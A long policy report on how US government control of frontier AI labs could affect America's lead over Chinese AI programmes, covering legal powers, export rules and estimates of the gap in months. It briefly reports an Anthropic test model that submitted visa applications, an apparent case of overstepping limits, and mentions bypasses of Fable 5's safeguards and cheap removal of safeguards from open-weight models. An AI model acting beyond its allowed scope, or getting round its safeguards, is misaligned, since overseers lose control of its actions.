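# How US government control of frontier AI labs could affect America's position against rival AI programmes

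## The American labs, their rivals and what is at stake

A frontier lab is a company that can train some of the world's most capable AI models. Most frontier labs are American, and the US government owns none of them, but it has begun to steer them. During 2026, federal officials tested new models before release, clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models, and barred foreign nationals from two of those models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for eighteen days in June. Some politicians and analysts want the government to go further and own the labs, or merge them into a single national project. Government control here means any state power, up to and including ownership, over what a lab builds, releases or sells, or over whom it employs.

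Supporters and opponents of government control both cite the rivalry with China. Supporters expect the state to guard American advances better than companies do and to put more resources behind them. Opponents expect control to slow the labs and drive away the researchers, investors and customers they depend on.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field in December 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores models on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Anthropic's newest model first of 74, with 65 points. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in mid-November with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third with 60. Meta and xAI, which makes the Grok models, also train models near the top.

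The labs' ranking depends on the measure used. Arena is a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. In late November, Google held the top three places there, Meta held fourth, and Claude Fable 5.2 was only seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly round-up by a Chinese technology news site. These votes record what users like. They are a poor guide to how well a model can do hard work, but may give some indication of which product will sell.

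The labs' ranking also changes fast. In early September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best model ranked tenth on the Intelligence Index and that a flagship promised for June had still not appeared. Ten weeks later, Google was third. A rule written for "the leading lab" could easily apply to a different company by the time it took effect.

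### What a frontier model takes

To train a model, a developer gathers an enormous amount of text, code and images and runs it through a neural network on many thousands of specialised chips. The network makes predictions, and after each batch the training software slightly corrects the numbers inside it, which are called the model weights. Later rounds of training use tasks with checkable answers, or ratings of the model's replies, to turn a good predictor into a useful assistant. The computing power used in training is called compute. Researchers decide on the network's design, the mix of data and which experiments to run on the chips, and much of what they learn is never published.

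Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a thief who copies them gets the result of the training without paying for it. A competitor can also reproduce some of the model's abilities without theft by training its own model on the better model's answers, a technique called distillation.

Running AI chips depends on industries that are slower to expand. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) traces the chain from a single cabinet of chips to a data centre and a country's total computing capacity, and accounts for the electricity and cooling water needed at each step. Its main point is that chips, power, water, data and skilled staff all take different lengths of time to expand, so a country with plenty of chips can still be held back by a lack of electricity to run them. The model is a diagram of causes without measured quantities,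 so it is much more useful for identifying which shortages to look for than for judging how severe they are.

Labs need compute to run their models as well as to train them. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54 for an average task on the Intelligence Index. A lab that wants to sell such a model widely has to pay for data centres before the customers arrive.

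Google and Meta can fund their AI work from their advertising businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on outside investors, some of which are also their suppliers: Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic and rent it computers, and Microsoft has long done the same for OpenAI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the labs' ties through cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and the market for researchers would make an outright takeover slow and legally messy. These ties also give the cloud companies influence. According to public reports cited in the article, Amazon's cloud division alerted US officials in June to a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, before the model was restricted.

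Sales to foreign customers help American labs pay for their next models, because training a model costs the same however many countries it is sold in. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* markets its new models to businesses and developers, who can be in any country. A measure that blocked foreign sales would remove that income without reducing the cost of training. Public money could replace it, but Congress would have to approve the spending.

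### China's developers, and everyone else

China has no single national AI project either. Its programme consists of competing firms that the state steers. Four of them have led in language models: Moonshot AI with Kimi, Alibaba with Qwen, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) with GLM, and DeepSeek. MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance follow close behind. The best Chinese model on Arena in late November was Kimi K3, which ranked 22nd, 39 points below the leader, a Google model. By the usual formula for such scores, this small gap means voters would prefer the Google model's answer about 56 times in 100.

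Harder tests show a wider gap between American and Chinese models. In late October Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points, when the best American model had 58. The best Chinese models whose weights were already public, from DeepSeek and Zhipu, scored 32, less than Anthropic's small and cheap Claude Haiku 5.5. But Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model on one of the nine tests, a set of command-line tasks. ByteDance and Alibaba also held sixth to eighth place in video generation on Arena in mid-November, according to the previous week's edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The lead, meaning the number of months a rival needs to match the best American model, is harder to establish than any of these scores.

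Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. The developer gives up some revenue and nearly all control over how the model is used, but it gains users, who keep the model whatever the Chinese or American government later decides. No leading American lab releases its best model this way.

Other countries matter less as rivals because, as Clancy and Naugle observe, recent advances have come mainly from a few nations. France's Mistral trains capable models, but no third country has a model near the top of these rankings. Other countries are still important customers and suppliers. Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, the Netherlands builds the machines that print them, and Google's AI division has its headquarters in London.

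### The five parts of strategic position

A country's strategic position consists of the capability of its models, its capacity to build more, the use of its models abroad, their military use, and its alliances. A ranking of models therefore covers only part of what the United States stands to gain or lose.

Capability is what the country's best models can do compared with a rival's, including models the public cannot buy. Public rankings can therefore understate what a lab has. Anthropic, for example, at first gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software.

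A country's capacity to build the next generation of models depends on chips, electricity, data and people. Clancy and Naugle propose measuring national power in AI by a country's total computing capacity and number of frontier models, and then asking what share of each it controls itself. They compare this with air power, where a country that buys its fighter aircraft may have a fine air force but depends on the seller for new planes. The quality of a country's current models and its capacity to build new ones can move in opposite directions, since it may have the best model of the year while its power grid or supply of researchers falls behind.

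Use abroad is the extent to which foreign firms, developers and governments rely on American models. It brings in money, and customers tend to stay because a company that has built its software around one supplier's model is reluctant to switch. China can compete for these customers with models well below the frontier, because many buyers do not need the best model and would rather have a cheap one that nobody can take away.

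However good a model is, it helps the armed forces only if they can get it on terms they accept and its maker keeps supplying it. Anthropic had placed its Claude models in classified government systems but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits. The Cairo Review notes that by June the National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, was reported to be using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

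Alliances here means the willingness of other states to supply parts, host data centres, share intelligence and keep their own technology from China. Clancy and Naugle assume that governments will come to manipulate access to AI, both country by country and through spheres of influence based on alliances. An ally that fears losing access can build sovereign AI, meaning models and computing capacity it controls itself, or download a Chinese model.

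The June restriction shows how these parts of America's position can conflict. The US government believed that someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards; Anthropic called the problem limited. If officials were right, keeping foreigners away from the model protected an American capability that a rival could have used. But on 16 June Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Fable 5 as the highest-scoring model in the world, with 60 points, and as "currently unavailable". The best model that customers could still get, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, scored 56, well above the leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and MiniMax, at 44, so the order did not give China the lead. The likelier harm was to the use of American models abroad and to alliances. Foreign buyers learned that Washington could remove an American model from the market at short notice, and The Cairo Review argues that each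 such intervention makes Chinese open-weight models more attractive. This account of incentives is persuasive, but it does not show how many customers left.

### The comparison to make

The useful question about any proposed measure is therefore whether it would improve America's position compared with leaving the labs as they are, and if so, which part of that position and over what period.

The period considered matters because the gains and losses from government control may arrive at different times. Pooling several labs' chips might produce a stronger model within a year or so, if it worked at all. If it also discouraged investors and researchers, that damage would take longer to appear, first in capacity and later in capability.

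Many disagreements are about which part of America's position matters most, so two people can agree on every fact about a measure and still disagree about whether to adopt it. Someone who expects AI to give one country a decisive advantage within a few years will put capability first and accept heavy losses elsewhere to protect it. Someone who expects a long economic contest, won by whoever gets AI into the most factories and offices, will care more about foreign use and alliances.

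Private management of the labs is neither perfect nor free of the state. Google missed its own date for a flagship model by months, and no regulator caused the delay. When a spy steals a company's model weights, the company bears only part of the harm because the country's lead also suffers, so it has reason to spend less on security than the country would want. Opponents of control show little by comparing a clumsy agency with a lab that never slips or leaks, and supporters make the same mistake if they compare real companies with an imaginary, competent ministry. In The Cairo Review's account of the Fable 5 affair, officials, cloud providers and labs appear to have improvised the decision.

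The present arrangement will also change. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared a US national project with a "light-touch" world, in which government mostly leaves AI companies alone. They thought light touch would bring economic benefits faster and provoke other countries less, but judged it untenable because they expected governments to step in as AI gained military and economic weight. They wrote that in May 2025, and the events of 2026 have mostly borne it out. Their ratings of the two paths are less useful here, because they measure the risk of catastrophe rather than American advantage over China, and a policy could do well on one and badly on the other. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an internationally agreed halt to frontier development. They rate the national project better on misuse by malicious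 actors, worse on war and on the lasting entrenchment of a bad regime, and no better on loss of control over AI itself.

Their argument about stability does apply here. By mid-2026 a presidential order had set up a voluntary process for labs to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release, and some executives reportedly believed that officials expected them to use it. The realistic alternative to a new measure is therefore private companies that are already under some government pressure and will probably face more. This changes how much difference a new measure would make. If Congress made the 30-day test compulsory, it would delay each model by 30 days at an ideal lab that otherwise released models as soon as they were ready. But at a lab that already submits its models, and spends those weeks on its own safety checks anyway, the rule might cause almost no delay and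 give the government correspondingly little that it did not already have.

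## The forms that control can take and the law behind them

Congress has not made a 30-day test compulsory. Much of what officials did to the labs in 2026 relied on a procurement contract, an export statute, or the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the White House, rather than on a law about AI. The table lists eight forms of control, from the weakest legal claim on a company to the strongest.

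| Form of control | Legal power | What the state gains | What the company keeps | Use on an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing before release | None needed, because the company consents | Early knowledge of what a model can do | The decision to release | Yes, on several labs |
| Government say over release | No general statute; three bills in Congress | A veto or a power to delay | Ownership, and sales of approved models | Informally |
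| Pressure through contracts | Ordinary procurement law | Terms of use that suit it | The right to refuse the work | Yes, on Anthropic |
| Supply-chain risk designation | Procurement statutes on sabotage | Exclusion of a supplier it distrusts | Its models and its other customers | Yes, on Anthropic |
| Priority orders | Defense Production Act, Title I | First call on products and capacity | Ownership and payment | Threatened only |
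| Export licences for models | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A say over which foreigners get the technology | Sales to Americans | Yes, on Anthropic |
| Equity stakes | A negotiated purchase with public money, or a new statute | A share of profits, perhaps votes | Day-to-day management | Talks only |
| Single national project | A new statute, with compensation | Direction of research, chips and staff | Little except the compensation | No |

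A measure's legal weight is a poor guide to its effect. A 10% stake in a lab, with a promise not to vote the shares, would give the government less influence over the lab's next model than an official's power to take that model off foreign markets overnight.

### Testing and release

The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examines models under agreements that companies sign voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to hand over early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Commerce Department took down its page about the new agreements shortly after posting it, which The Cairo Review interprets as a sign of how unsettled the policy was. President Biden's 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy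 Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed a different kind of replacement, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether an unfinished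 model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to those trusted partners, and the order does not set the time between that release and a public launch. A lab that followed the whole route could therefore wait longer than 30 days to sell its model to the public. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous for some other reason, such as skill in biology, would not qualify. The order also states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

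The finished framework is secret. The White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller labs objected. Without seeing the rules, small developers cannot plan around them and foreign customers cannot judge how likely Washington is to delay the next model.

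*White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, by the law firm King & Spalding, quotes Senator Bernie Sanders's complaint that the June order "is voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans". The executives who thought officials expected early access anyway may also be right. The order creates no duty, but a company that sells to the government and needs federal help with power and permits may not feel free to decline.

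*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model was released. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit how fast a lab's models improve. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three and welcome it, but note that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Of all the bills' provisions, SAFE's limit on the pace of improvement matters most for the contest with China, because it would bind American labs whether or not Chinese labs accepted anything similar.

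### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration has so far preferred voluntary promises to legal controls. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI). They agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and only a vague reference to future laws.

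On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its mandate is to keep the United States in the lead and protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

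*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Force has no statutory authority. It cannot fine a lab or block a model, but its members have powers through their other posts. Ferguson's commission investigates companies, Michael's department buys from them, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. A request from the four therefore carries more weight than the Force's lack of statutory authority suggests.

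Its first official meeting, on 15 October, began a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). They discussed no new laws or rules, but Michael is to build a system for labs to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports. The first case before them was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

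By early December the Force had produced a timetable but not yet its findings. The six companies agreed to hire outside auditors, form internal monitoring teams and publish plans for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board-level review by the same date. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, these pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish. The pledges take up little of the labs' time. Their value to the country depends mainly on the reporting system, since the government can do more about a stolen model if it hears of the theft within hours rather than months.

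### The government as customer

An agency can put almost any lawful condition in a contract, and a company that dislikes the condition can turn down the work. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude began this way.

A supply-chain risk designation is harsher. Procurement statutes let the Pentagon and other agencies exclude a supplier when an adversary might use its products to sabotage or spy on government systems. Congress had compromised equipment and software in mind, but in early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, an American company that officials were quarrelling with over terms of use. Officials can use a designation to get a model only by threatening it, because once they carry it out, the government loses the supplier. The company keeps its technology and its private customers, except those who stay away to protect their own federal contracts.

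### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles remain in force, and most of their provisions expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

Title I lets the president require companies to accept government orders for national defence and fill them before any others. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. The company receives payment, and the Act protects it from lawsuits by customers whose orders it delays. Title I could give the Pentagon access to a lab's model, or time on its chips, ahead of other customers.

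Title II of the Defense Production Act let the president requisition property. Congress allowed it to lapse in 1953, along with the powers over wages and prices, labour disputes and credit in Titles IV, V and VI. The Act therefore no longer contains the power that would come closest to nationalizing a lab.

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government lend, guarantee loans, promise to buy, or install equipment in private factories to create supply that the market would not. The Pentagon used it in July 2025 to buy a stake in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. For AI, the government could use it to help pay for secure data centres or power plants, if Congress provided the money.

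Title VII contains the general provisions. It lets the government demand information from industry, a power that was the basis for the 2023 reporting rules. It also lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence and gives them a legal defence against antitrust suits, which labs would need if they pooled research. The power to review foreign investments is also in this title.

Lawyers disagree about how far Title I reaches. The Act plainly applies if the Pentagon orders a model that a lab already sells, on the lab's usual terms. It is less clear whether the Pentagon can demand the same model without the lab's limits on use. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and the lab could argue that its limits are such terms. That argument would be weaker if the lab had already granted exceptions to other agencies.

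A demand that a lab retrain a model to stop refusing certain tasks is harder to justify, because the same regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply. A lab would say that a model with different behaviour is a new product, which its researchers would have to design, and that Congress provided Title III for cases where the government wants something that does not yet exist. Officials would answer that manufacturers routinely adapt products to military specifications, that the Act is worded more broadly than the regulations, and that the Commerce Department can rewrite those regulations. They could also cite March 2020, when Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to make them with a specialist firm, so the order did not test what happens when a company refuses.

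The lab's argument seems slightly stronger. Even if officials won in court, they would depend on unwilling researchers to do the work well, and half-hearted work is harder to detect in an AI model than in a ventilator.

### How export rules reach people inside the country

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before certain goods, software or technology go abroad. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the department treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Letting someone read a file or explaining its contents in conversation can count as a release. The rule does not apply to American citizens, permanent residents, or people with refugee or asylum status.

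If the Commerce Department required a licence to send a lab's training methods to India, the lab would also need one before it could show them to an Indian engineer working in California on a visa. The lab would have to apply for the licence, move the engineer to other work or restrict the engineer's access to the methods. A lab with many foreign researchers would face this choice hundreds of times.

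It is less clear how the rules apply to a model. In January 2025 the Commerce Department classed the weights of the largest closed models as controlled technology, but it dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Chatbot users never receive the model's weights, and the department has generally not treated remote use of software as an export. The June 2026 export order, which kept foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, therefore went well beyond the ordinary deemed-export case. Published technology falls outside the rules, so licence requirements can restrict an American company's closed model far more easily than an open-weight model that is already online.

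Export control appeals to officials because it is fast. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge agencies in court, so a lab has few quick ways to fight an order.

### The constitutional limits

In April 1952 President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, because a strike threatened supplies for the war in Korea. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had no power to do it. Congress had earlier declined to authorise seizure as a way to deal with strikes, and Truman had not used the procedures in the statutes that did allow the government to take property in some cases. Justice Robert Jackson added the test that courts still use, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action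 and weakest when Congress has opposed it. If a president seized a lab today, that power would be near its weakest, because Congress once granted a power to requisition property in the Defense Production Act and then let it expire.

Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment would still require the government to pay just compensation, which normally means market value. Basu cites reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking funds at about $1.4 trillion. At those valuations, buying both companies would cost about $3.4 trillion. Even without a full takeover, an order to give a lab's weights or training methods to a competitor might count as a taking that requires compensation, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property.

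The First Amendment is a less certain limit. Some courts have treated source code as speech, and in 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that a social media company's choices about what to show users can be protected expression. A lab could argue that its decisions about what a model will refuse to say are similar. The government would reply that it is regulating what a tool does. The free-speech argument is stronger when officials punish a company for its public views, as Anthropic argued they had done when it challenged its designation.

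### Buying shares

The government can own part of a company without seizing it. In August 2025 it acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. Most of the money came from grants Intel had already won under the 2022 CHIPS Act but not yet received. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 percent if Intel gave up majority control of its chip factories.

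The stake did well as an investment at first, and was worth about $16 billion at the end of 2025, when Intel's shares were at around $37. But Nvidia and SoftBank also invested in Intel at about the same time, so the rise in its share price is weak evidence of what the government contributed, and a share price does not measure whether Intel has become better at making advanced chips. Intel warned investors that having the state as a large shareholder could hurt its sales abroad, where it earned about three quarters of its revenue, and expose it to other countries' rules on subsidies. An American AI lab with customers around the world would face the same risks if the government took a large stake in it.

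In early June 2026 Trump showed interest in similar stakes in AI companies. Senior officials held preliminary talks with OpenAI, Anthropic and others about buying shares or sharing profits, according to reports cited in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Sanders wants to go much further and have the public own half of each large AI company.

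The Intel deal is a poor model for either plan. Intel needed money and was waiting for federal grants that officials could turn into shares. The leading labs have plenty of willing investors, and $8.9 billion would buy less than 1 percent of OpenAI at the valuation it was seeking. To get a stake large enough to matter, the government would need a very large appropriation or a law that made companies issue shares to the public, and shareholders would challenge such a law as a taking.

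### Soft nationalization, two years on

In 2024 the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that government control of AI labs would grow without a takeover, a process they called soft nationalization. They were responding to the popular forecast that Washington would gather the labs into a Manhattan Project for AI. They thought that officials would see private competition as a source of the American lead, that companies of this size would resist a takeover with every legal and political means, and that the government could get most of what it wanted with lesser measures. They listed thirteen groups of such measures, each ranging from mild to severe. Limits on customers, for example, could start with identity checks and end with a government agency as the only distributor. They expected officials to use more of these measures as national security concerns grew.

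The government has already done much of this while leaving the labs private. It has obtained early access to models, restricted foreign customers and pressed a supplier over the uses that the supplier forbids. By mid-2026 The Cairo Review judged that soft nationalization was already under way. It expected the state to gain visibility through tests and reports, then a say over releases and users, and then to bring the labs into classified work and give them priority for chips and power. The state would take ownership only if all these steps failed or a crisis struck.

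The events of 2026 did not follow that sequence. The Pentagon was in a dispute over military use, which belongs to the last stage before ownership, months before Trump signed an order for voluntary tests. Officials imposed a severe restriction on two models in June and withdrew it within three weeks. In the autumn, after a run of alarming incidents at the labs, the White House chose a pact without penalties. Talk of federal shareholdings began in the same month as the testing order, before anyone could say that lighter measures had failed. Control has grown since 2024, but unevenly, and some of it has been reversed.

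Cheng and Katzke's idea is also very broad. If a reporting rule and a government monopoly on distribution both count as soft nationalization, almost any future short of a takeover will seem to confirm the theory. Their claim that ownership will remain a last resort is easier to disprove, but two years without a national emergency are a weak test of it. The Cairo Review names events that could push Washington further, including a Chinese breakthrough, a leap in capability that officials discover too late, and military dependence on the models. Another is a model that its own developer considers too dangerous for general release, and the Review counts Anthropic's Mythos as an early case. Mythos brought more government involvement but no takeover, which is modest evidence for the theory.

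### For ownership and against all control

The best case for public ownership starts from the fact that the public suffers most of the damage if weights are stolen or a model attacks a hospital, while shareholders keep the profits from moving quickly. An owner with enough votes can tell the company to spend more on security, whereas a regulator can act only through rules it has to write in advance and defend in court. If AI comes to earn much of the nation's income, shares would also give the public a direct claim on it. Ownership might also be more predictable for customers than the present mixture of requests, threats and sudden orders.

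All of this depends on the government being a good owner. Owning half of the shares would give officials a financial interest in the sales of companies they also have to test and, if necessary, stop. Foreign governments that use these companies' models, for example in their tax offices, would also know that the American state part-owned the supplier.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects every form of government ownership or central control. He argues that nobody knows in advance which designs and uses of AI will succeed, and that competing companies find out by trying many at once. Officials who owned part of the industry would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and would close off the alternatives. Thierer would instead address the risks and the distribution of gains through broad taxes and rules that apply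 to everyone.

This is a serious objection to a single national project, which would replace several competing efforts with one. It is much weaker against a 30-day hacking test, because five companies would still compete to build the best model afterwards. Competition also does not correct the labs' weak incentive to guard their weights. Thierer's general rules would have to make up for that, and a rule strict enough to do so would itself be government control in the sense used here.

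## Measuring the American lead

A country that is further ahead can accept more delay without losing its lead. A rule that held back every American model by two months would use up half of a four-month lead, but only a sixth of a twelve-month one. In 2026, informed people estimated the American lead at anywhere from zero to a year, largely because they were measuring different things.

### Counting the months

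The simplest way to measure the lead is to find an American model with the same score as a Chinese one and count the months between their releases. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By this method, the forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the gap at under two months. But it estimated that the true gap was nearer six, because Anthropic was already running Mythos internally in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only weeks before releasing it.

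The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index, because a single test can overstate a model's ability. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Using data up to May, it later found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. This newer figure does not directly measure the gap between China and the United States, although the highest-scoring open models in Epoch AI's data are Chinese.

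In the same data, the size of the American lead depends on which model is used for comparison. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lead is eight months if measured from GPT-5's release and five if measured from Gemini 3 Pro's.

CAISI (2026) runs its own tests. For DeepSeek's V4 Pro, in April, it used nine sets of tasks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and committed itself to them before seeing the results. It then treated the models like students sitting an exam. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

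p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI puts old and new models on one scale by finding the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its capability. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

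DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. On one set of school competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92%, but such tests are now too easy to separate good models. On PortBench, a CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%. PortBench is private, so developers cannot train their models on it. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reported that DeepSeek estimated it was three to six months behind, so the company seems to have discounted its own results.

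By June the gap looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's new model matched GPT-5.2 overall, which was six months older. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

### What Kimi K3 did to the estimates

In May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable 5 until early 2027. K3 came first in Arena's coding ranking and third on Artificial Analysis's index, slightly behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. RANE (2026) pointed out that these rankings left out Anthropic's Mythos. Much of the reaction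 was in line with the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 tests published by Moonshot, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, and most likely six. He noted that Moonshot had run every test at maximum effort, and thought that distillation had probably made K3 look better in tests than in practice.

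Amodei had been talking about hacking, where K3 was much weaker. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. K3 never built an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers few tests and does not estimate the lag in months, but its results are hard to reconcile with K3 having matched the best American models.

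The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation for the uneven results. A developer can copy only the answers the better model gives, and American labs block many requests for help with hacking, so there is probably less to copy on that subject.

K3's weakness in hacking did not reassure Washington for long. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models. The committees' chairmen wrote that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. They cited an unnamed American lab, which said in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That five-month gap is close to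 six months, and the gap was about seven months if Anthropic had Mythos in February. But Zhipu's model is open-weight, and the chairmen noted that anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

| Who estimated the lag | Chinese models considered | Months behind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Combined index |
| DeepSeek, reported by Gordon | V4, April 2026 | 3 to 6 | Its own judgement |
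| CAISI | V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 | Its own tests |
| Amodei, reported by Axios | All, May 2026 | 6 to 12 | Most dangerous cyber abilities |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 overall, 4 in hacking | Its own tests |
| Fedasiuk, reported by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce | Kimi K3, July 2026 | None | Public rankings |
| thezvi | Kimi K3, July 2026 | At least 4, probably 6 | Personal judgement |

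Most of this evidence fits an American lead of four to eight months in publicly released models. Unreleased American models would add to that lead, but outsiders cannot check by how much. July's near-tie had ended by late October, when Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the best American model on Artificial Analysis's index.

### Money and chips

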